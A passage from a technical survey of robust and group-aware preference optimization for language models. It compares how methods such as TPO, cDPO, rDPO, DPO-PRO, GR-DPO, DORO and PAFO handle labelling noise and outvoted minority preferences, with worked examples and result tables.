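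For a positive margin, the slope is $\sigma(m) - 1 + \rho$, which is zero when the implied preference probability is $1-\rho$. The best margin is therefore $\log\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}$ when $\rho$ is below one half, and zero otherwise. A radius of 10% gives a margin of 2.20, the same as cDPO's limit at a 10% flip rate.

cDPO's smoothed loss simplifies to $-\log\sigma(m) + \epsilon m$ for every margin, where $\epsilon$ is the assumed flip rate. TPO's label-level loss is the same as cDPO's when the margin is positive and the same as plain DPO's when it is not. With $\rho$ set to 10%, TPO's gradient weights for the three comparisons with losses of 0.1, 0.5 and 2.0 are −0.005, 0.29 and 0.86. cDPO's differ only in the last, which is 0.76. TPO therefore stops increasing the margin on comparisons that the model fits well but keeps DPO's full gradient weight on those it fits badly, including any with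 wrong labels.

The difference matters on contested prompts. In the two-group example, an adversary with a 10% allowance reverses a tenth of the labels for A and none of the labels for B, because only reversing labels for A raises the loss. A's share falls from 74% to 66.6%. cDPO reverses a tenth of the labels in both directions, which leaves A with 69.2%.

Unlike DPO-PRO, this loss works with ordinary single labels, because it applies the same allowance to every label, however certain the label looks. This also means it can't distinguish a clear-cut comparison from a close one. In *TPO*'s sensitivity tests, the label radius had the most influence of the three radii. Moderate values helped, and overly large ones reduced accuracy. In one timing test, the label term added only about one minute to training, while the prompt shifts added about ten.

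### Rankings of several responses

Some datasets rank several responses to each prompt. Wu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization*, extend label uncertainty to these rankings. (They are a different team from the one behind Dr. DPO.) They use the Plackett-Luce model, which treats a ranking as a series of choices: the best response from the whole list, then the best of the rest, and so on. If $g_i$ is beta times the log-probability ratio of the response in place $i$, the loss on a ranking of $K$ responses is

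$$\sum_{i=1}^{K}\Big[\log\big(e^{g_i} + e^{g_{i+1}} + \dots + e^{g_K}\big) - g_i\Big]$$

With two responses, this is the DPO loss. The adversary may move a share $\rho$ of the probability from the recorded ranking to any others, and it maximizes the loss by moving that entire share to the ranking with the highest loss. The robust loss is therefore $1-\rho$ times the loss on the recorded ranking plus $\rho$ times the loss on the highest-loss ranking.

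The worst ranking lists the responses from the lowest score to the highest, the reverse of the model's own order. Sorting therefore finds it without checking every possible ranking, of which there are 24 for four responses and over 3.6 million for ten. If a response stands directly above one with a lower score, swapping the two raises the loss. The swap leaves the total of the subtracted scores unchanged and changes only one logarithm, the one for the choice that begins at the lower of the two places. The sum inside that logarithm now includes the higher score instead of the lower one, so it grows. Repeated swaps lead to ascending order. With scores of 2, 1 and 0, the loss is 0.72 for the model's own order and 3.72 for the reverse.

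For two responses, the worst ranking is the reversed label if the margin is positive and the recorded label if it is negative. The robust loss then equals TPO's label-level loss.

Wu, Qian and colleagues tested the method on UltraFeedback, with four responses per prompt and two kinds of error. A near-tie error swaps the two neighbouring responses with the closest scores, and a top-rank error moves a lower response to first place. The table gives results for Qwen3-8B as Kendall's tau, which is 1 if the model ranks clean test responses in the correct order, 0 if its ranking is unrelated to that order, and −1 if its ranking reverses it. "Total variation" is a version of Mandal and colleagues' robust DPO.

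| Training rankings | DPO | Total variation | KLDPO | Listwise, not robust | Listwise, radius 0.05 | Listwise, radius 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.316 | 0.338 | 0.331 | 0.362 | 0.347 | 0.340 |
| 40% near-tie errors | 0.291 | 0.319 | 0.318 | 0.348 | 0.356 | 0.333 |
| 100% near-tie errors | 0.281 | 0.310 | 0.310 | 0.322 | 0.327 | 0.319 |
| 40% top-rank errors | 0.302 | 0.282 | 0.296 | 0.321 | 0.329 | 0.293 |
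| 100% top-rank errors | 0.039 | −0.056 | −0.016 | 0.103 | 0.146 | 0.076 |

A radius of 0.05 did 0.015 worse than no robustness on clean rankings and between 0.005 and 0.043 better on noisy ones. The pattern was the same on the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. But a radius of 0.10 did worse than no robustness in all five conditions on the 8B model and in four of five on the smaller one. More noise should favour a larger radius, so either the method is very sensitive to the radius or some of the smaller differences are due to chance.

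In a second experiment, the model generated its own responses during training and a reward model ranked them. Before this training, GPT-4 preferred Qwen3-8B's answers to the dataset's chosen ones 24.6% of the time. After training without robustness, the share was 25.0% with two responses per prompt and slightly lower, 23.8%, with four. With a radius of 0.05, it was 27.7% with two and 28.9% with four.

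### Whether label uncertainty is less cautious

*Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* lists lower average utility among the risks of KL and Wasserstein sets. Kim and colleagues say that DPO-PRO avoids the excess caution of methods whose adversary controls the whole dataset, because such an adversary can put weight on unlikely prompts and responses that hardly matter in use. That objection applies less to KLDPO than to Wasserstein sets, because KLDPO only reweights the observed comparisons.

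A better argument for separate limits is that they give a milder worst case for the same radius. Suppose nine of ten comparisons have a margin of 1, the tenth has a margin of 5, and the adversary may reverse 10% of the labels. If the limit applies to each comparison separately, the average loss rises by 10% of the average margin, or 0.14. If it applies to the dataset as a whole, the adversary reverses the tenth label and the average loss rises by 0.5. Separate limits also make training simpler, because the worst case for one comparison doesn't depend on the others and small batches give unbiased gradients. For log-linear policies, Wu, Qian and colleagues prove that training gets within $\delta$ of the lowest robust loss after about $1/\delta^2$ rankings in total. Mandal and colleagues' guarantee for robust DPO needs about $1/\delta^4$ comparisons.

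The experiments only partly support the claim. When every training ranking had a wrong response in first place, KLDPO and the total variation method did worse than DPO on both Qwen models, while label uncertainty at a radius of 0.05 improved on its own baseline. But on clean rankings, these two whole-dataset methods beat DPO on the 8B model, and label uncertainty slightly lowered performance. *TPO* compared a label-only version with WDPO on a small Qwen model. The label-only version lost less accuracy when the test data matched the training data, but WDPO did about as well or better under every kind of shift. Kim and colleagues did not test DPO-PRO against KLDPO or WDPO. DPO-PRO can also be over-cautious, since its win rate on clean UltraFeedback labels fell steadily as the radius grew.

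Using label uncertainty to protect an outvoted group also makes training very cautious. In the two-group example, DPO-PRO's range would have to extend from the pooled 74% down to group 2's 10%, which takes a radius of about 2.1. At that radius, DPO-PRO would learn nothing from any pair with a majority below about 91%, including pairs on which the two groups agree.

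## Telling a minority preference from a labelling error

Suppose a developer has 100 labels on one prompt, each from a different anonymous annotator, and 74 of them favour response A. The two-group example, with its 20% minority, produces this split. So does a population in which everyone prefers A nine times in ten but a fifth of the labels are flipped. Of the 26 labels for B, on average 18 come from the minority in the first case and 18 are flipped labels in the second. In both cases, the other 8 come from people who usually prefer A but chose B this time.

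If the labels are wrong, the model should learn a 90% preference for A. If the minority preference is real, no single number suits everyone. Naming the group in the prompt would let the model serve both groups, and where that isn't possible, the worst-group objective gives 50%. Maximizing average reward across people, which Shirali and colleagues favour, would give a margin of (0.8 − 0.2) × 2.20 = 1.32, or a 79% preference for A. A real minority preference therefore does not always justify a smaller margin than DPO's.

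### What each objective learns from the same labels

The next table gives the preference for A that each objective reaches on this pair, given enough data. The last two columns give the resulting loss for people who prefer A 90% of the time and for those who prefer B 90% of the time. Before training, both losses are 0.693.

| Objective | Implied preference for A | Loss, people who prefer A | Loss, people who prefer B |
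|---|---|---|---|
| GR-DPO, group not named | 50% | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| KLDPO, temperature 1 | 63% | 0.518 | 0.936 |
| cDPO, flip rate 20% | 64% | 0.499 | 0.974 |
| DPO-PRO, radius 0.04 | 65% | 0.490 | 0.993 |
| DPO | 74% | 0.406 | 1.242 |
| Dr. DPO, beta-prime 2 | 89% | 0.326 | 1.999 |
| rDPO, flip rate 20% | 90% | 0.325 | 2.083 |
| Dr. DPO, beta-prime 1 | Tends to 100% | No limit | No limit |

DPO matches the observed share, 0.74. cDPO mixes the share with its reverse, 0.8 × 0.74 + 0.2 × 0.26, and rDPO reverses that kind of mixing, (0.74 − 0.2)/(1 − 0.4). DPO-PRO subtracts the width of its range, 0.09, from the share. KLDPO and Dr. DPO raise the odds, 0.74/0.26 ≈ 2.85, to a power. For KLDPO the power is $\tau/(1+\tau)$, which is one half when $\tau = 1$, so the odds become 1.69. For Dr. DPO the power is $\beta'/(\beta'-1)$, which is 2 when $\beta' = 2$, so the odds become 8.1, and the power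 grows without limit as $\beta'$ falls towards 1.

If the 26% comes from wrong labels, the third column gives everyone's loss on their true preferences, and the fourth applies to no one. In that case rDPO is exactly right, and GR-DPO's 50% wastes the data. If the minority is real, rDPO triples the minority's loss, from 0.693 to 2.083, and harms it more than plain DPO would. Dr. DPO's 89% is close to the truth in the first case only by luck. If the flip rate were 10%, A would win 82% of the labels and the same setting would give 95%, even though the true preference would be unchanged.

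A method's intended purpose doesn't determine its effect. cDPO is meant for wrong labels, yet on this pair it does about as much for an outvoted minority as KLDPO at a temperature of 1, because both shrink the margin. rDPO is also meant for wrong labels, but it widens the margin. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that flip rates of 5% to 20% cover most real annotation noise. Depending on which rate in that range a developer chose, rDPO could give anything from 77% to 90% on these labels.

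The other methods in the table receive only the labels, so they would learn the same thing whether the 26 labels for B came from a minority preference or from random mistakes. GR-DPO also receives a record of who belongs to which group. If those 26 labels were random mistakes, each group would have the same 74% of labels for A, and GR-DPO would return 74%. It returns 50% only because the recorded groups split 90/10 and 10/90.

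### What anonymous labels leave open

A better loss function cannot recover the missing information. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove this for a general model of annotators that doesn't rely on Bradley-Terry. Score a label for A as +1 and a label for B as −1, and let $m_z$ be the average score that person $z$ would give if asked about the same pair many times. Three quantities describe the population:

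- the average of $m_z$ over people, $\mu$;
- the variance of $m_z$ between people, $v$, which the paper calls persistent disagreement;
- the share of responses, $a$, that express no strict preference, such as a tie or a refusal, but that the interface forces into a choice.

The model assumes that people without a preference choose as if by a fair coin, so anonymous forced choices reveal $\mu$ and nothing else. Any values of the other two are possible as long as

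$$a \le 1-|\mu|, \qquad v \le 1-a-\mu^2$$

A 74% share means that $\mu$ is 0.48, so persistent disagreement could be anywhere from 0 to 0.77. It is 0.41 in the two-group example and 0 with random flips. The share would also be 74% if 48% of responses were firm choices of A and the other 52% were coin tosses by people who didn't care.

These populations generate the same distribution of labels, so collecting more labels would not help tell them apart. Saravanan and colleagues show that any test for distinguishing two such populations must be wrong at least half the time in one of them.

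Shirali and colleagues reach a similar result about rewards. With at least two responses and two types of user, no method can learn from anonymous comparisons which response has the higher average reward. They also considered estimating only how much the reward difference varies between people and using that to correct DPO, but no M-estimator (a method that minimizes an average of losses over data points) can estimate this variance consistently from anonymous labels.

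A model of varied preferences can still be fitted to anonymous data, but what the variation means then depends on the model's assumptions. *MixDPO* (Imai, Heydari et al., 2026) treats DPO's beta as a random quantity and learns its distribution, to capture how strongly people hold their preferences. Every value of beta is positive, so the model assumes that people agree on which response is better and differ only in how consistently they choose it. In the 74% pair, the 26 labels for B would count as lapses by people who favour A. When beta is drawn from a gamma distribution, the gradient on a comparison shrinks towards zero as the model fits it worse, similar to Dr. DPO. The paper reports larger margins than DPO's on average across demographic subgroups of PRISM, a dataset with over 1,500 annotators. That average doesn't show whether margins improved for people who disagreed with most of their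 own subgroup.

### Asking the same person twice

Two labels from one person on one pair can separate the explanations. Random mistakes make people contradict themselves as often as they contradict each other, whereas a minority with firm preferences contradicts the majority and stays consistent with itself. Saravanan and colleagues prove that the gap between the two rates of contradiction is exactly half the persistent disagreement:

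$$D_{\text{different people}} - D_{\text{same person}} = \frac{v}{2}$$

In both versions of the example, two different annotators disagree 2 × 0.74 × 0.26 = 38.5% of the time. If the minority is real, an annotator asked the same question twice changes their answer only 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of the time, compared with 38.5% if the flips are random. If a developer asked 50 annotators twice, about 9 would change their answer in the first case and about 19 in the second, with a standard deviation of around 3 in each.

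That is a small survey for one pair, but a preference dataset has many thousands of pairs, so Saravanan and colleagues suggest collecting repeats on a smaller calibration subset. They propose asking again or abstaining if many responses express no preference, and otherwise personalizing when persistent disagreement is high and removing noise when it is low. In simulations with matched anonymous labels, a rule that used only those labels did about as well as chance. Repeats identified the cases that needed personalization, and an option to abstain identified those that needed another question. Only the combination reliably identified both of these and the cases that needed noise removal, with at most 64 repeats and 64 abstention-enabled labels per pair. For the same settings, the formal guarantee would require about 9,000 repeats on a single pair at 95% confidence.

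Shirali and colleagues use pairs of labels from the same person to correct DPO. Let $J_{AA}$ be the probability that someone picks A both times and $J_{AB}$ the probability that they pick A and then B. Their estimate of the variance in the reward difference is

$$V = \frac{J_{AA} - (J_{AA}+J_{AB})^2}{\sigma'(\bar\Delta)^2}$$

where $\bar\Delta$ is the average reward difference and $\sigma'$ is the slope of the sigmoid. The numerator is the variance, between people, in the probability of choosing A. In the two-group example, $J_{AA}$ is 0.65 and $J_{AB}$ is 0.09, which gives a numerator of 0.10. With random flips it is zero.

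The corrected method predicts how often A should win from both the average reward and this variance. It relies on a Taylor expansion, which is accurate when people differ mildly, but here they differ strongly. At the correct average margin of 1.32, the uncorrected formula predicts that A wins 79% of the time and the corrected one predicts 61%, while the true rate is 74%. The correction worked better in Shirali and colleagues' own simulation, which had three types of user and 40 possible responses. DPO favoured compromise responses, while the corrected version correctly favoured the two responses with the highest average reward.

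Two labels per person are enough to detect persistent disagreement but may not be enough to rank responses by average reward. In *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, Aiyer and Shao (2026) study how many repeated labels this ranking requires. They start from the fact that a win rate compresses strong preferences. One label per person reveals the average of $\sigma(\Delta)$ over people, but the ranking depends on the average of $\Delta$, and the two averages can favor different responses.

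One of their estimators collects $d$ repeated labels from each person. If a person picks A $W$ times, their score is $H_W - H_{d-W}$, where $H_k$ is the sum $1 + \frac12 + \dots + \frac1k$. The estimator averages these scores across people. With one label each, the average is A's share of wins minus its share of losses. As $d$ grows, the expected score approaches the person's true reward difference. For someone who picks A 90% of the time, that difference is 2.20, and the expected score is 0.80 with one label, 1.72 with five and 2.01 with ten.

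The number of repeats needed from each person grows as $\log(1/\Delta_{\min})$, where $\Delta_{\min}$ is the smallest gap in average reward between any two alternatives, and no method can do better in the worst case. Averaging ordinary maximum likelihood estimates needs at least on the order of $1/\Delta_{\min}^2$ repeats. A randomized version uses a constant number of repeats per person on average, though some people still have to answer many times. These results assume that rewards are bounded. In Shirali and colleagues' example of a response that 90% of people slightly prefer and 10% find offensive, the estimator above would need about 50 repeats from each person before the estimated average reward favoured the other response.

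Few datasets have enough repeated answers from the same person to the same question. Aiyer and Shao note that LM Arena, a public site where people compare chatbots, had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users in its January 2024 data. That is an average of under three votes per user, mostly on different questions. Repeated answers also have to be independent. Annotators who remember their first answer will tend to give it again, so a slip would look like a firm preference and the estimate of persistent disagreement would be too high.

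Even perfect repeats can't distinguish labelling errors from wavering preferences. If everyone contradicts themselves 38.5% of the time, they may all prefer A 90% of the time and sometimes mislabel, or they may label correctly but prefer A only 74% of the time. rDPO is right in the first case and plain DPO in the second.

### Changing the question

Another option is to ask each person to choose one of three responses, which Chidambaram and colleagues call a ternary preference. They show why two responses are too few using a population split into halves with exactly opposite rewards. For any pair of responses, the labels split 50/50, just as they would if everyone were indifferent.

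Asking people to choose from three responses can distinguish a divided population from an indifferent one. Suppose half the population gives three responses rewards of 2.2, 0 and −2.2, and the other half gives them −2.2, 0 and 2.2. Every pair still splits evenly, but when people choose from all three, only 10% pick the response with reward 0, compared with 33% in an indifferent population. Chidambaram and colleagues apply an econometric theorem by Fox and colleagues, which shows that one such choice per person can identify the whole distribution of preferences. The theorem requires that rewards are linear in known features, that the responses vary enough, and that which responses people see is unrelated to what they prefer. Two-way choices would also work if each person made many of them, but the number needed grows with the number of parameters in the reward model.

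They tested this with EM-DPO on the three artificial personalities from their regret experiment, two of which are opposites. Each simulated person made one choice. The figures show the accuracy, in percent, of the best policy for each personality.

| Training | First of opposed pair | Second of opposed pair | Third personality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 53.2 | 51.2 | 66.6 |
| EM-DPO, two responses | 51.5 | 55.0 | 65.1 |
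| EM-DPO, three responses | 58.4 | 58.4 | 63.4 |
| Separate DPO with true groups and more data | 76.0 | 77.3 | 71.0 |

Adding a third response helped the opposed personalities by 7 and 3 points and slightly hurt the other one. Some of the gain may arise because a choice among three responses carries more information than a choice between two. A cruder method, which clusters people by the text they chose and doesn't depend on the theorem, also improved by 1 to 2 points. The result is still far from what is possible when the groups are known.

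Ternary choices also don't identify mistakes. The theorem assumes every choice is sincere, apart from the randomness in the logistic model. If each person makes only one choice, the data look the same whether a fifth of people have opposite preferences or a fifth of choices are reversed by mistake, however many responses are offered. Careless clicks might produce different data, since they would land on either of the other two responses at random.

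Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, add ratings instead of options. Their reward model gives each response a mean and a spread. Comparisons can't determine both, because doubling every mean and every spread leaves the predicted choices unchanged. Labels for whether each response clears two quality thresholds can. If a response clears a threshold of 0 in 84% of judgments and a threshold of 1 in 50%, and judgments follow a normal distribution, its mean and standard deviation must both be 1. The thresholds also supply the fixed zero point that comparisons lack. But a single spread combines lasting disagreement with carelessness. Fang and colleagues also took their threshold labels from reward models and language model judges, so the learned spreads may partly describe those scorers instead of people.

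### Mistakes that repeat

Suppose a fifth of annotators misread the instructions and consistently marked the response they liked less. They would consistently disagree with everyone else, and a developer who grouped them would see a 10/90 split within the group. Repeats, linked identities and group labels would all point to a minority preference that doesn't exist. Saravanan and colleagues acknowledge that persistent disagreement may reflect different marking criteria or readings of the task as well as different values.

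Researchers have simulated an apparent preference for short answers both as a minority preference and as a labelling error. In the film review experiment in MaxMin-RLHF, by Chakraborty and colleagues, people who like short answers are a minority whom training should protect. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) instead flips labels in Anthropic's HH data to create a bias towards shorter responses, and scores methods by how well they ignore it. Dr. DPO did worse than plain DPO when the paper flipped 20% or more of the labels in this way. A model can easily learn such a consistent pattern, so the flipped labels needn't be the ones it fits badly.

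Sometimes the content of a comparison shows that a label is an error when the counts can't. *RE-PO* (2025), which estimates how trustworthy each label is, gives an example from a widely used dataset. The prompt asked for only a single number from 1 to 14. The response labelled as better began with the right number but went on to add unrelated problems, some with wrong answers. The method assigned that label a confidence of about 4%, and the label is clearly wrong because the response broke the instruction. Most disputes about tone, politics or length can't be checked this way because the prompt has no instruction that would settle them.

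Methods for cleaning preference data tend to assume that one response in each pair is really better. *Clean First, Align Later* (2025), a benchmark of such methods, defines an unreliable label as one that favours the worse response. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) reports that estimates of noise in public preference datasets range from slight to nearly 50%. It also notes that preference labels are subjective and that ambiguous prompts attract more disagreement, so the higher estimates may well include many sincere differences in preference.

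### Trimming first, then taking the worst case

Discounting a real minority is one danger, and the opposite danger is that the adversary puts its weight on noise. *DORO* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) studied this second problem before DPO existed, using COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. Two DRO methods had lower accuracy than ordinary training, both on average and for the worst-off demographic group, and their accuracy fluctuated from one step to the next. Zhai and colleagues then removed the 200 training examples with the highest loss under ordinary training, retrained, and repeated this until 1,000 of the 5,049 were gone. On the remaining data, DRO was accurate and stable. When they flipped 20% of the remaining labels at random, ordinary training was barely affected, but both DRO methods became much worse.

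Their remedy, distributional and outlier robust optimization (DORO), combines the two kinds of reweighting. At each step it discards the fraction $\epsilon$ of the batch with the highest losses and applies the worst-case objective to the rest. In their experiments on COMPAS, photographs of faces and online comments, DORO performed better than DRO and was more stable. *DORO* presents the method as both fair to unknown groups and resistant to outliers.

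The method's result on the 100 labels depends heavily on its settings. Suppose the worst-case objective is the average loss over the worst-fitted fifth of the data. Without trimming, that fifth consists entirely of labels for B whenever the model leans towards A, so training ends at 50% for A. If DORO first discards the worst 20 labels, all of them for B, then 74 labels for A and 6 for B remain. The worst fifth of these is 6 labels for B and 10 for A, and the model settles at 62.5%. Averaging over the worst half of the remainder instead gives 85%.

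No setting lets the method distinguish minority preferences from labelling errors when it discards labels. About 14 of the 20 discarded labels are the minority's choices if the minority is real, or mistakes if the labels are wrong. DORO works when the model fits outliers worse than it fits minorities, which is plausible for corrupted records but much less so for a reversed preference label.

*Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (2024) adds the same kind of trimming to a milder form of DRO and describes the trimming as an "optimistic" layer. Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, are more critical of DORO. They point out that its algorithm is not guaranteed to reach the solution its theory describes, and that worst-case objectives of this family are inherently sensitive to extreme data points.

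Their alternative treats contamination and distribution shift as separate problems. Before training, an attacker may replace a share $\epsilon$ of the clean data with arbitrary data. After training, the users may differ from the clean population by up to a fixed Wasserstein distance. For models such as logistic regression, protecting against this shift means adding a penalty on the size of the parameters. Contamination then affects only the estimates of certain data averages, for which robust statistics has reliable methods. The bound on the resulting error in the worst-case loss is proportional to $\sqrt{\epsilon}$, so cutting contamination from 4% to 1% halves it.

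DPO with a log-linear policy is a form of logistic regression, so the approach could in principle carry over, but it would still not protect an outvoted group. The version of the shift that Li and colleagues analyse for classification changes a data point's features but never its label, so it covers users who phrase things differently but not those who want something else. The contamination model lets the corrupted share be anything, including a coherent 20% who prefer B, so a developer who sets $\epsilon$ at 20% gets a guarantee only for the other 80%.

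Guo, Yi and Wang (2024), in *Learning from Noisy Labels via Conditional Distributionally Robust Optimization*, handle contamination differently, using data in which several annotators label the same item. They estimate the probability of each possible true label, allow for errors in that estimate by taking the worst case near it, and assign labels only to items where the evidence is strong. This suits medical images, which have a correct diagnosis. The estimate depends on how often each annotator errs, so in preference data, an annotator who consistently disagreed with the majority would appear to have a high error rate.

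## Groups that are small, unknown or misreported

A worst-group objective protects only the groups it is given. Ramesh and colleagues used countries, and Zhao, Xiao and colleagues used US demographic traits such as gender and income. *TPO* forms groups by clustering vector representations of the prompts and responses with K-means. MaxMin-RLHF and EM-DPO infer types of annotator from people's choices. Any of these groups can contain people whom the group's average doesn't describe.

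### Subgroups inside a well-served group

Suppose the two groups in the running example live in the same country, and the developer treats that country as one group. Its average loss under the DPO policy is 0.573. Annotators in a second country answer different questions and split 60/40 on them, so their loss is 0.673, the lowest possible for that split. A worst-group objective would shift weight to the second country, whose loss can't be reduced, even though a fifth of the first country's annotators have a loss of 1.242.

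A small subgroup can have a high loss even when its group's average loss is low. Since losses can't be negative, a subgroup that makes up a share $s$ of a group with average loss $L$ has an average loss of at most $L/s$. For the 20% subgroup in this example, the limit is 2.87, about four times the loss before training.

Naming more traits doesn't always help. Suppose there are equal numbers of younger women, older women, younger men and older men. Younger women and older men have a loss of 0.3, while older women and younger men have a loss of 1.0. Women, men, younger people and older people then all average 0.65, so a developer who checks one trait at a time finds no difference. Combining the traits would reveal the problem, but five traits with four values each give 1,024 groups. *Robust Mixture Models for Algorithmic Fairness Under Latent Heterogeneity* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds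 that defining such groups by hand requires arbitrary cut-offs for continuous traits.

Developers may have no data on the traits that define the groups. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics*, a survey by Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025), notes that EU data protection law restricts the collection of data on ethnic origin, political opinions and religious beliefs, and that many people choose not to share such details. Developers can use proxies such as location, but a weak proxy may hide or exaggerate a disparity.

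Clustering text requires no personal data, but it mostly separates topics. It cannot separate two annotators who disagree about the same pair of responses, because both have read the same text. In *TPO*'s experiments, across two models and five test conditions, reweighting six clusters without the method's other protections changed worst-group accuracy by −0.5 to +1.3 points compared with DPO. The limit on how far the weights could move may also have kept the effect small.

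Liu and colleagues learn the groups during training instead. One network uses demographic traits to divide each person's membership among several hidden groups, and separate networks make the predictions without seeing those traits. The training loss combines the average error with the worst hidden group's error. The method improved worst-group performance on three regression datasets, but they didn't test it on preferences. The method also lets the model influence the groups used to compute its loss. In the published formula, spreading everyone evenly over four groups cuts each group's loss to a quarter of the average error without improving any prediction.

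### Estimating the loss of a small group

The group that looks worst off is often just the one with the least data. Suppose ten groups all prefer one response 90% of the time and the model has fitted this exactly, so every group's true loss is 0.325. Nine groups have 2,500 held-out comparisons each, and the tenth has 25. The tenth group will have 2.5 dissenting labels on average, but the actual count must be a whole number, so its measured loss will be too high or too low. There is a 46% chance of three or more dissenting labels, in which case the group will almost certainly appear to be the worst off. Otherwise, it will almost certainly appear to be the best off.

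The model can memorize a small group's comparisons, so the group's loss on the training data tends to be lower than its loss on new data. GR-DPO then gives the group too little weight.

*TPO* proves a bound on the distance between the trained parameters and the best ones for its objective. For log-linear policies and data with good coverage, the bound is of order $n_{\min}^{-1/4}$, up to logarithmic factors, where $n_{\min}$ is the number of comparisons in the smallest group. The adversary may put weight on any group, so the proof allows for the least accurate group loss estimate, whose error is of order $n_{\min}^{-1/2}$. Because of the loss's curvature, this error bounds the square of the parameter distance, which gives the fourth root, as in the bound for KLDPO.

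Halving the bound therefore takes 16 times as many comparisons from the smallest group, and more comparisons from the other groups don't help. If the smallest group supplies 100 of 10,000 comparisons, the bound is about three times as large as for a single group of 10,000. Using finer groups explicitly protects more people, but makes the loss estimates less accurate. The bound may be too pessimistic when the group weights can change only slightly, because an error in a small group's loss then has less effect on the objective.

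### Regularization in large models

In 2019, Sagawa and colleagues found that group DRO on its own failed with large neural networks. The networks could fit every training example, so training loss fell close to zero in every group, leaving no high-loss group to give more weight. Performance differed between groups only on new data. Group DRO worked once they combined it with early stopping or an unusually strong penalty on the size of the parameters. Worst-group accuracy then rose by 10 to 40 percentage points on one language task and two image tasks, while average accuracy stayed high.

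GR-DPO has the same problem. Most preference datasets have one label per pair, so a large model can push the loss on every training comparison towards zero. GR-IPO keeps the margins bounded, but a model can still reach a margin of one half on every training comparison, which makes every group's loss zero.

Developers need held-out data from the worst-off group to choose the penalty strength or decide when to stop training. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested group DRO and other corrections on image classifiers trained on little data with very small minority groups. The models easily overfitted the few minority examples, and the validation sets had too few for reliable tuning. Delzer and Bender argue that earlier evaluations, including the original group DRO paper, made tuning look easier because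 their validation sets had plenty of minority examples. With 25 held-out comparisons, an accuracy of 60% has a standard error of about 10 points, so a developer can't reliably choose between settings that differ by 5 points.

Counterfactual knowledge distillation, which adds altered images to the training set, was the most consistent method in the tests. It is harder to apply to preference data, because someone in the group must give each altered comparison a new label.

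### Sharing features between reward models

In MaxMin-RLHF, a minority's reward model learns only from the minority's comparisons. If the minority is also the worst-off group, the policy optimizes the least reliable reward. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) repeated the film review experiment from MaxMin-RLHF and found that the minority had to be about 20% of the population before the method served it roughly as well as the majority.

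Suppose a reward is a weighted sum of $d$ features of the prompt and response. MaxMin-RLHF estimates all $d$ weights from the group's own $N_u$ comparisons, and the bound on its error shrinks as $N_u^{-1/2}$. SharedRep-RLHF instead writes group $u$'s weights as

$$\theta_u = B\,w_u$$

where $B$ is a matrix with a small number $K$ of columns and $w_u$ is a list of $K$ mixing weights that sum to one. Every group's comparisons help to estimate $B$. GPT-2's final layer has 768 features, so a separate reward model would have to learn 768 weights from the minority's data. With $K$ at 2, the minority has only one number of its own to learn, which is how to divide its weight between the two shared columns.

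Mukherjee and colleagues state an error bound for every group that depends only on the size of the whole dataset. The bound can't be right in that form, because it would apply even to a group with a single comparison, which isn't enough to estimate the group's mixing weights. The proof takes one group's error outside a sum over all the groups. A more plausible bound would have one term for the shared columns that shrinks as the whole dataset grows, and another for the mixing weights that shrinks as the group's own comparisons increase.

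The experiments used simulated preferences. In the film review task, the majority wanted short reviews and the minority wanted short, positive ones. In the mathematics task, both groups valued correct answers, but the majority wanted brief ones and the minority wanted detailed explanations. The table shows the percentage of each policy's responses that scored higher by the minority's criteria than those of a policy trained on the true rewards.

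| Minority share | Reviews, MaxMin-RLHF | Reviews, SharedRep-RLHF | Mathematics, MaxMin-RLHF | Mathematics, SharedRep-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 21.38 | 25.26 | 19.92 | 29.72 |
| 5% | 25.21 | 26.01 | 4.93 | 25.32 |
| 10% | 28.31 | 31.80 | 11.43 | 28.90 |
| 15% | – | – | 30.52 | 24.92 |
| 20% | 23.97 | 31.49 | 31.65 | 22.76 |

The paper's headline gain of up to 20% in win rate comes from the mathematics task with a 5% minority. MaxMin-RLHF's policy there had a win rate of 30% by the majority's criteria but only 5% by the minority's, so the poorly estimated minority reward had failed to protect the minority. MaxMin-RLHF outperformed the paper's method by 6 points with a 15% minority and by 9 points with a 20% minority. We would expect this pattern if shared features reduce noise but also restrict the preferences a group's reward can represent. But MaxMin-RLHF also did much better with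 a 1% minority than with a 5% minority, despite having less minority data, so results may vary widely between training runs.

In a third test, on dialogue, the smaller group didn't have the lowest reward, and SharedRep-RLHF raised that group's win rate by only 1 or 2 points. All three tasks were designed to give the groups something in common. If two groups want opposite things, the majority's comparisons can show which features matter, but not whether the minority prefers more or less of them.

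### Users with rare preferences

A personalized reward model takes information about the user as an input, so in principle it can serve everyone. But Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026) found in *PAFO* that existing personalized models were less accurate for users whose preferences were rare in the training data. They use the term "support rate" for how common a user's preferences are. Developers can use this rate to define a minority without asking about demographic traits.

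Their method, Pareto fairness optimization (PAFO), has three steps:

1. Train a personalized reward model on everyone's comparisons. This model serves as the majority's specialist.
2. Train a copy of it further on each minority group's comparisons to make a specialist for that group.
3. Train a single final model on everyone's comparisons to match the margins of the relevant specialist, along with the original labels.

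The final model needs no group labels when people use it, but it does need the user's identity and past choices. The aim is a Pareto improvement, in which some groups gain and none loses, whereas a max-min rule can allow a loss for the majority if the minority gains.

The table gives percentage accuracies. On Personal-LLM, the minority is the 15% of users with the lowest support rate. On DSP, it is the users with one of three types of preference, each held by 5% of users.

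| Reward model | Personal-LLM, minority | Personal-LLM, majority | DSP, minority | DSP, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 56.67 | 87.88 | 31.47 | 78.76 |
| Personalized | 70.33 | 89.29 | 69.67 | 78.40 |
| Personalized, minority upweighted | 73.33 | 90.12 | 72.73 | 76.38 |
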